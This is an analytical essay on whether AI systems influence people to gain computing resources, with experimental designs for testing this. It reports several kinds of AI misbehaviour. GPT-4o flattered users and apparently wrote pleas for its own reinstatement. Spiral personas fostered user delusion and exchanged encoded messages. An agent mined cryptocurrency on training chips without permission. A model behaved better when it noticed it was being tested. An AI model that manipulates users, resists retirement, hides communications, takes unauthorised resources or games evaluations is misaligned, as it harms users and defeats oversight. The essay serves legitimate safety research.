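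The campaign to keep GPT-4o extended its availability in ChatGPT by about six months. It may not have increased the total compute used by AI systems, because people who lost GPT-4o could still have used GPT-5 on the same company's chips. The total would have risen only if disappointed users would otherwise have stopped using AI, and some of them would have moved to a competitor instead. The campaign therefore affected which model people used, and only indirectly how many chips anyone bought.

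*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief for an audience, so these figures describe the public campaign better than they describe GPT-4o's users.

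Users who protest when a company removes a tool they have built a business routine around are defending their own interests, which is enough to explain that part of the campaign. Users' attachment to the model is a better candidate for by-product influence, because the model's writing style produced it.

Training for approval could explain that manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward. Some testers had thought the model slightly "off", but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI launched it because users in a trial had responded well.

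The April update is a clear example of approval shaping a model in a way nobody wanted. But OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release, so the people who protested in August were defending a different version. The evidence from April makes it plausible, but does not prove, that ratings also made that version warm, though less so. Either way, training could not have rewarded the protest itself, because nobody had yet campaigned to save the model. If training for approval made the model warm and that warmth led people to campaign for it, the campaign was a by-product of the training.

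The same may not be true of later models. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) explains that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality and new controls for warmth. A trait that helped GPT-4o return has therefore influenced its successors, which is a simple form of selection with inheritance. OpenAI copied a style that customers liked, and there is no sign that it copied any tendency to recruit defenders. Still, if customers stay with the warmer models and OpenAI keeps making them warmer for that reason, the warmth will exist partly because of the resources it brings.

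GPT-4o seems to have written some of the pleas for its own return. Adele Lopez, who studies how chatbots affect their users, quotes an OpenAI employee in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* as saying that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were clearly written by the model. People routinely ask chatbots to write their complaints for them, so this doesn't establish whether the users or the model had the idea. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Nobody has published the conversations that would show whether GPT-4o suggested protesting to users who had not considered it. It would also be useful to compare how it responded when users mentioned the retirement of another company's model. If it urged protest only on its own behalf, its influence would have the kind of specificity that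 biologists look for when they study whether a parasite is directing its host.

OpenAI's decisions are easier to explain, because they are what a business acting in its own interest would do. It restored GPT-4o because some paying customers wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model after improving the replacements, when only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, since people without a subscription could not choose it. But the company gave way when it risked losing customers and stopped giving way when the risk had shrunk. Wu also reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly hoped GPT-4o would die soon, so not everyone at the company had grown fond of it. OpenAI has not released its figures on cancelled subscriptions, which would show how much the campaign mattered.

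### Spiral personas

Lopez's main subject is a stranger group of users, whom she first described in 2025. They post on behalf of AI personas that claim to be self-aware and write obsessively about spirals and recursion. These *spiral personas*, as Lopez calls them, became common around the start of April 2025, and the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

According to CivAI's article, these users' earlier interests gradually disappeared from their posts, and the AI seemed to write most of what replaced them. Some users shared "seeds", short prompts that produce similar personas in other people's chats. Others saved "spores", descriptions of a persona that let it continue on a different model. In about 30% of cases, the persona and its user started a project, such as an online forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Some personas exchanged messages in an encoding that most people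 cannot read at sight. Lopez decoded some of these messages and found a publicity plan with three posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on the blogging site Medium.

The users gave time, attention and publicity, and many seem to have been worse off for it. Lopez thinks most of the personas encouraged false beliefs, pushed people towards mania or made them dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI gained some heavy users. If what spreads is a pattern of text, the pattern gained readers and copies. The personas' requests were mostly for memory and continuity between chats, and Lopez reports none for data centres.

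By-product influence explains how the personas began. Lopez found that GPT-4o took up the spiral theme with little encouragement and without a seed. A model that learned to please users might also learn to be mystical with those who enjoyed mysticism. One user who recovered confronted the chatbot, which replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this reply may have been another attempt to please, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

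Selection could have taken over once people began to copy seeds and spores, because seeds that produced eager users would have spread further. *Persona Parasitology* set out what one should then expect to see:

- Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to one way of spreading or one kind of user. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.
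- Features that help a persona spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should become universal, while decoration such as spirals should drift.
- If developers tried to suppress the personas, versions that evaded the measures should appear, perhaps within months.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of strains, so the first prediction has not been properly tested. In a March article, Lopez still described one family of personas with one set of themes. According to the essay, strains would take longer to appear if few people were affected, because the patterns would have had little time to reproduce. Uniformity would therefore be only weak evidence against selection.

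The other two predictions are difficult to score because they partly describe what Lopez had already seen. The personas were seeking continuity, spreading seeds and writing in code before the essay appeared. Supporting the predictions would require evidence that these habits became more common afterwards, or that evasion increased after a specific countermeasure. Observers have instead reported a decline. Lopez found that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated, without analysing any data, that such submissions had fallen to between a half and a third of their earlier number.

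### What happened when the model went away

Several observers attribute the decline to the loss of GPT-4o, which would make its retirement a natural experiment, comparable to deworming a toad or deleting a gene from a virus. Removing the model should have reduced the personas if they depended on it, but not if they were portable patterns of text that could continue on other models. Lopez reports that users had successfully transferred them to most of the major models.

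However, GPT-4o was not removed all at once. Lopez measures the decline from 7 August 2025, treating that as the model's retirement date, but paying users regained access within days and kept it until February 2026. About half of the accounts were already inactive by December, when subscribers could still use the model. Even the February removal was incomplete, since OpenAI promised continued API access in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

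According to Wu, OpenAI also made a change in between: in September 2025, it began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had selected. This might have disrupted the personas as much as a removal would. News reports about chatbots and delusions may also have put people off, and online crazes often fade without any intervention.

The count of accounts is also limited because Lopez chose accounts that were already posting about spirals, so the number still posting could only stay the same or fall. Half of the people posting about any new hobby in the summer might also have stopped by December. The number of new cases would be more informative. One reader of *Persona Parasitology* argued that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, but gave no figures.

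OpenAI's decisions made a better comparison possible in principle. Free users lost GPT-4o in August and never got it back, while paying users lost it, regained it and lost it again. Biologists ran a similar test when they removed the gene *egt* from a virus and then restored it. If new personas had become rarer among free users but remained common among paying users until February, that would be good evidence that GPT-4o sustained them. But Reddit posts do not record who had a subscription, and OpenAI has not published the usage data.

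For now, the decline mildly favours the view that the personas grew mainly out of one model's habits, because a pattern that spread well by itself should have survived the changes better. The evidence is too poor to support a stronger conclusion. However, about half of the accounts continued, which that model's habits alone would not explain if their owners had moved to other models.

### Agents that take computing resources directly

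In the cases so far, people decided to give resources to an AI system, but an AI agent with access to computers may be able to take them without persuading anyone. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an agent had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that earn digital money. Its tasks did not require this, and nobody had asked for it.

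The agent may not have gained anything. Mining took chips away from its own training, and the earnings would go to whoever controlled the account that received them. The agent might have mined because money is useful for almost any goal. It might also have stumbled on mining while trying out commands, or copied it from text about computer intrusions, where mining is common. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know whether mining ever raised the agent's reward, whether the agent tried to spend the proceeds, and how many similar training runs had no such incident.

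None of the three explanations for expansion applies directly, because the agent took compute without changing anyone's view of how much to buy. Direct acquisition is also easier to detect than influence, at least in principle, because a program that nobody ordered leaves traces in computer logs, while a purchase order signed by a manager who has been persuaded looks like any other.

Taking resources can still lead to expansion. In the fish model by Jensen and colleagues, the parasite only takes energy, and the fish responds by eating more. Suppose hidden mining used 5% of a company's chips and nobody noticed. To serve its customers as well as before, the company would need about 5.3% more chips, because the mining would use 5% of the new ones too.

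## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

In these cases, no one could compare what people did with what they would have done without the AI system, or with a different one. Experiments can allow that comparison for decisions about compute. The designs that biologists use to study infected animals apply fairly directly.

The table gives the result to expect from each design if one explanation accounts for most of the orders under study.

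| Test | Human-driven expansion | By-product influence | Resource-directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal:** some teams plan without AI advice | Orders stay the same | Orders fall | Orders fall |
| **Deletion and repair:** developers remove one part of a model's training, then restore it | Orders stay the same, whatever the model writes | The tilt comes and goes with optimistic text or general user ratings | The tilt comes and goes with a reward or goal linked to resources |
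| **Specificity:** the model advises on vans, ordinary servers and AI chips | Orders do not follow the advice | The tilt covers anything the training favoured, whether or not AI systems can use it | The tilt covers only compute that the system or its developer can use |
| **Conflict of interest:** rival developers' models advise on the same purchase | Orders do not depend on which model advises | The models mostly lean the same way | Each model favours compute for its own developer |
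| **Dummy:** a consultant or a fixed text gives the same advice | AI advice adds nothing | The same words have about the same effect | The same words have about the same effect, but the AI system may change them when its resources are at stake |
| **Dose:** teams use the advice for longer | Orders stay the same | The effect may grow as teams come to trust the system | The effect may grow for the same reason |
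| **Timing:** the advice can or cannot affect a purchase | Orders stay the same | The tilt is there even when nobody is buying | The tilt may appear only when somebody is buying |
| **Mechanism:** researchers alter the model's representation of its own resources | Orders stay the same | The advice stays the same | The advice changes, if the model plans |

Removal tests whether AI influence causes orders, but not whether that influence functions to acquire resources, because removing it would reduce orders in either case. Resource-directed influence is distinguished from by-product influence mainly by the tests of specificity, conflict of interest, and deletion and repair.

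### Taking the advice away

A company could copy the deworming experiment on cane toads by choosing at random which of its planning teams get AI advice, then comparing what the teams order. A firm with 60 regional teams that each plan their own capacity could give 30 of them an AI forecasting system. The system should run on hardware outside the teams' budgets, since the teams using it would otherwise need extra chips to run it. If they still order more than the other teams, the advice has changed their decisions.

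Another version gives every team AI advice and randomises what the advice recommends. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 400 employees in South Korea, who divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products and could earn a bonus if their choices performed well. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise the original choice. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over to the final choices. Four in five participants revised their choices, and those who did moved about halfway towards the recommendation. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect.

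If directors behaved like these employees, and one version of the adviser recommended 20,000 chips while another recommended 12,000, average orders would differ by about 3,000 chips. Boards discuss their decisions and hear other advice, so the real figure could be quite different. The experiment also measures only how much a tilt in the advice changes decisions. It would not show whether the system companies use is tilted.

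A short trial could miss much of the effect, because people's response to advice changes as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose that some people always have the advice, some never have it, and the rest start or stop at randomly chosen times. This makes it possible to estimate four effects:

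- global effect = result with advice all along − result with no advice ever
- immediate effect = result the first time people get advice − result with no advice ever
- habituation effect = result with advice all along − result the first time people get advice
- skilling effect = result just after people lose the advice − result with no advice ever

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose teams without advice order 12,000 chips, teams that get advice for the first time order 12,600, and teams that have used it for a year order 14,000. The immediate effect is 600 chips, the habituation effect is 1,400, and the global effect is 2,000. A trial that lasted one planning round would have measured only the immediate effect, which is less than a third of the global effect.

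Suppose also that teams that lose the system after a year still order 13,000. Unlike the dewormed toads, these teams would not have gone back to normal. A company that switched off its adviser and saw orders fall by 1,000 would then underestimate the adviser's influence by half. Wang and Baiocchi developed their method for yes-or-no decisions and algorithms that stay fixed during the trial, so researchers would have to adapt it for a trial with language models and order sizes.

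### Changing the model's training

Swapping one model for another is a crude test because the two differ in many ways. The experiments on the viral gene *egt* suggest a better test, in which one suspected cause is removed and then restored.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows how researchers can find the part of training to remove. When a user asks for the name of a running shoe brand, language models typically answer Nike, but when the user asks for a recommendation, they answer Brooks. Parikh followed three open models whose developer had released a saved copy after each stage of training. The earliest copies, which had only learned to continue text, already leaned towards the recommended brands in sentences phrased as advice. Training on example answers had little effect on the choice. During preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better,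 the probability of choosing the recommended brand over the better-known one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points.

The data for that stage contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one family of models, Parikh's search found only three in which the preferred answer named the recommended brand. An investigator who found no advice about chips in a model's training data therefore could not conclude that training had nothing to do with a tilt. One of the three models also shifted its choices by about 8 points towards the brands favoured by the model that had graded the answers, though Parikh used the grader's current version as a stand-in. A tilt may therefore pass from one model to another, in which case an investigator would have to start with the grader to explain it.

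Parikh compared stages but did not remove and restore anything. A developer could do this with the forecasting system by retraining it several times from the last saved copy without the tilt, leaving out the analysts' optimistic reports, the user ratings and the reward for customers' growth in use one at a time, and then restoring each. If only the reward for growth made a difference, and only for chips, the influence would very probably be resource-directed. The developer would also have to check that the retrained models still forecast well in general. A model might stop overstating demand only because it no longer forecasts anything properly, just as some larvae may have failed to climb because they died too soon.

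Retraining can also hide a tilt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic found that training a model on dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test without reducing it in separate audits. Researchers should therefore measure the tilt on tasks not used in the retraining.

An easier kind of deletion and repair changes only the system message. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with good and bad words. On the public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Google's Gemini 98% of the time. Through the developer API, which left out the usual message about its identity, it did so 53% of the time, close to chance. The rate rose back to 94% when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell below 1% when they told it that it was Gemini.

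The preference also affected business decisions. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software slightly higher when the software ran on whichever model GPT-4o identified itself as. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced such preferences.

This looks more like a by-product than a way of gaining resources, since a model that promotes Gemini under a false identity does nothing for its own developer. Models given the identity of Kingo, an invented system, even favoured Kingo, and training cannot have rewarded sales of a product that does not exist. But if training rewarded a model for promoting its developer, the model could have learned to favour whatever it takes itself to be, because the identity developers give it is normally true. It would then do the same under a false identity.

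### Whose compute the advice favours

A fuller test of specificity than comparing chips with vans would narrow the comparison in steps, from delivery vans to warehouse space, ordinary servers, AI chips, and finally AI chips reserved for the models of the adviser's own developer. Trabelsi and colleagues narrowed their comparisons in this way, but nobody has extended the method to compute.

Each step should use old business cases where the eventual demand is known. Otherwise a model could seem biased towards chips because demand for chips really was growing faster than demand for vans. The cases should also be too obscure for the model to have learned the outcome in training.

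Researchers would have to separate a bias towards expansion from a habit of agreeing with the user. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gave models the same questions from users with opposite leanings. In several of its examples, both users got answers that sounded balanced but moved them towards the model's own view. A similar test for chips would present the same plan from a director who wants to expand and from one who does not. If only the eager director gets encouragement, the model is agreeing with its users. If both do, the model favours expansion, though the test would not show why.

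The last step of the ladder also tests conflicting interests, as the experiments with two tapeworms in one copepod did. Researchers would ask models from three rival developers for advice on the same chip purchase, and would vary which developer's models the chips would run. General enthusiasm for AI should shift all three models' advice in the same direction, whereas the models would disagree if each favoured its own developer.

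There are signs of both patterns. Parikh reports that when users asked for an AI assistant recommendation, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. Yet Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other developers' models did. If the models were promoting their developers' revenue, Google's should have favoured those products too. These results fit better with an attachment to the model's own identity, of the kind Lehr and colleagues describe.

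An AI adviser's bias toward expansion may not show up in its numerical forecasts. Betley and colleagues had users ask for research papers that would help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid offer from another company. One paper argues that people can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. An adviser could similarly give an accurate demand forecast but leave out an article about cheaper ways to serve the same customers, so a trial should record which facts the adviser selects.

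One could also block the way the model's advice influences the directors. Suppose they announce that they will ignore demand forecasts and decide based on cost. A model that had only picked up optimism about demand would keep overstating it. If the model instead began to understate costs, it would look much more like an agent in the strict sense that Carroll and colleagues discuss.

### The same advice from a consultant

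The counterpart of the nylon implant is a source that gives the same advice but has nothing to gain from more compute. A trial could divide teams into four groups. In the first, teams discuss their plans with the AI system; in the second, they read the system's recommendation as a fixed text; in the third, they read the same text under the name of a human consultant who does not sell chips; and in the fourth, they read a neutral document of the same length.

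*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a workable task. Its participants play city managers. They make a forecast, receive advice presented as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the advice influenced them.

If the consultant's text worked as well as the conversation, people would be responding to an optimistic argument, whatever its source. That would undercut the idea that AI has special influence over its users, but it would leave the functional question open. A consultant could read a model's slanted forecast to the board word for word and have the same effect, and the reason for the slant would still lie in how the model came to write it.

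Starks also proposes comparing the brains of infected female wasps with those of healthy females that leave their nests of their own accord. The equivalent test for companies would compare the chip orders of firms advised by an AI system with those of firms that doubled their orders without consulting one. If the orders had the same size, timing and stated reasons, the advice may only have triggered something that companies do anyway.

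### Whether the tilt waits for a purchase

Researchers can test whether a model gives more optimistic forecasts when a forecast could influence a purchase. They can request the same forecast as a classroom exercise, for a company that has no money to spend, and for a company that will place an order next week. Optimism from the training text should appear in all three. A system that planned to gain resources would have a reason to be optimistic only for the company about to place an order.

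A real purchase might also make a model more careful or more eager to please, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with an equally expensive order for vans. Finding no difference would be evidence only against planning. If training rewarded high chip forecasts, the model might produce them in every context, just as a worm acts on its host whether or not a fish is nearby.

### Looking inside the model

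In a model that plans, the counterpart of a manipulation factor might be an internal representation of the model's own resources. The forecast would then rise because the model represents an order as providing more chips for itself. *Interpretability* research, which tries to work out what happens inside models, now has tools for testing this.

One tool is a *probe*, a simple program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on models that were playing games, and cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could show that a model represents who would own the chips without showing that this affects its forecasts. The paper therefore tests whether the strength of an internal signal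 helps predict choices after accounting for the actual incentive. The equivalent test for chips would check whether forecasts rise with the signal when the business case stays the same.

Changing the signal gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used *steering*, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity. It paired a pattern associated with good or bad states with one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose between the zones. The choices shifted in proportion to the steering strength, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was almost absent in a model that had only learned to continue text, and emerged during preference training.

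Researchers could do the same with a representation of the model's own resources, strengthening it in some runs and suppressing it in others. If the forecasts for chips rose and fell with it while those for vans did not, the representation would be a good candidate for the manipulation factor. The test would also have to show that random patterns of equal strength don't change the forecasts, because a large enough disturbance might change any answer.

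Finding a tilt without knowing where to look is harder. *AuditBench* (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not disclose when asked, and had an AI investigator try to find them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and collected its answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, a newer tool called NLAs is useful for suggesting what a model might be doing, if someone checks the suggestions by other means.

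Researchers can use interpretability to test a specific suspicion about a given model, but as of late 2026 they cannot use it to certify that a model has no interest in compute. They also need access to the model's weights, which only the developers can give for the leading closed models. Even a perfect view of a model's internals would leave a gap, because a tilt toward compute that came from a reward or from selection needs no representation of the model's resources, and only the tilt's history would show why it exists.

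### The chip order in numbers

How much such results should change anyone's mind depends on how likely each result is under each explanation. For the company that ordered 20,000 chips, we might assign a probability of 0.80 that the order was human-driven, 0.18 that it resulted from by-product influence and 0.02 that it resulted from resource-directed influence. All figures in this example are invented.

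Researchers first run a randomised trial with teams much like the company's directors, and the teams with AI advice order more chips. If the advice has no effect on such people, this result is a fluke that had a 0.05 chance of happening. If the advice does have an effect, the trial had a 0.9 chance of finding it, whatever the reason the advice favours larger orders. The researchers then run a second trial in which the chips would run either the models of the adviser's own developer or those of a rival. The advice again increases orders for the developer's own models, but has no effect on orders for the rival's. If the advice has no effect in general, this result would take another fluke, with a chance of 0.05. The chance is 0.1 under by-product influence and 0.7 under resource-directed influence.

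The table applies Bayes' rule to both results, dividing by the total each time so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

| | Human-driven | By-product | Resource-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Chance of larger orders with AI advice | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| **Probability after the first trial** | **0.18** | **0.74** | **0.08** |
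| Chance that the effect vanishes for a rival | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Product of all three numbers | 0.0020 | 0.0162 | 0.0126 |
| **Probability after the second trial** | **0.06** | **0.53** | **0.41** |

After the first trial, the human-driven explanation has lost most of its support. By-product influence is still nine times as likely as resource-directed influence, because the result was equally likely under both. A larger or more precise trial of the same kind could not change that ratio. The second trial lowers it to nine to seven.

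These probabilities depend on the assumed likelihoods. The 0.05 for the human-driven explanation assumes that the directors would have responded as the teams in the trial did. But perhaps the directors had already decided in February, and the trial shows only how undecided people behave. If that raises the chance of the first result under the human-driven explanation to 0.3, the probability of that explanation after the first trial is 0.57, not 0.18. The 0.1 for by-product influence may also be too low, since a model might favour its own developer merely because it has more information about that developer. If the figure were 0.35, the probability of resource-directed influence after the second trial would be 0.18, not 0.41.

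### What stands in the way

Groups that work without AI are becoming hard to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment that randomly selected the tasks on which software developers could use AI (METR, 2026). More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks this made AI look less useful than it was. In a trial on chip orders, the teams that rely most on AI would likewise be the most likely to refuse.

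People who agree to go without AI may use it anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its comparison group did so, which left a gap of about 70 percentage points in AI use between the groups. If advice added 1,000 chips to the order of each team that used it, a trial with that gap would find an average difference of only about 700 chips per team. Researchers who measure the gap can correct for it, at least roughly. They can also avoid the problem by giving everyone AI advice and varying its content, as Choi and colleagues did. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose.

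Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become much better at noticing them. More realistic tests can partly solve this problem, and Anthropic has added measures to increase realism to Petri, its automated testing tool. For chip orders, the best test may be ordinary use. A company could have the system write forecasts for every real decision but show them only to some teams, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The model would have no sign that anything unusual was happening, and the researchers would also know what advice the other teams had missed.

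A model that favours its own developer's chips may be choosing a name it knows well rather than acting out of self-interest. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered models one real skincare brand and nine invented ones that differed only in name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, though they had nothing to gain from it. Comparing models from rival developers helps, because models that choose by fame should all favour the same company. But developers may also train their models to answer questions about the company, which would make each model most familiar with its own developer. The cleanest control is an invented developer like Kingo's, which no model can know. As another control, Betley and colleagues separately asked models how capable they thought each system was, to see whether honest opinions about quality could explain the favouritism.

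A trial can also miss influence that works through markets. Suppose that companies would order 10,000 chips each if nobody had AI advice. Half of them get it and order 12,000, and their rivals, afraid of falling behind, order 11,500. The trial measures a difference of 500 chips per company, although the advice has added 2,000 to each order in one group and 1,500 in the other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising at the level at which participants affect one another, which here would mean giving AI advice to some whole regions or industries and not to others. This could work for small firms that rent computing capacity, but four companies account for a large share of the world's data-centre spending and watch each other constantly. For them, experimental markets with paid participants are probably the best substitute.

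Finally, the first published results will probably overstate the effect, as they did in research on parasites. Suppose AI advice has no effect on orders, and 20 teams run trials, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team finds an effect is 64%, and if only that team publishes, readers will see a single positive trial. In the chip-order example, the first result would then lower the probability of the human-driven explanation only from 0.80 to about 0.72.

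Researchers can guard against this by registering every trial in advance and publishing the failures. *Principles and Guidelines* also sets a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a 0.5% chance of a false positive, which would cut the 64% to about 10%. Other teams will have to repeat the trials, which they can do only if developers keep the exact version of the model available after replacing it.
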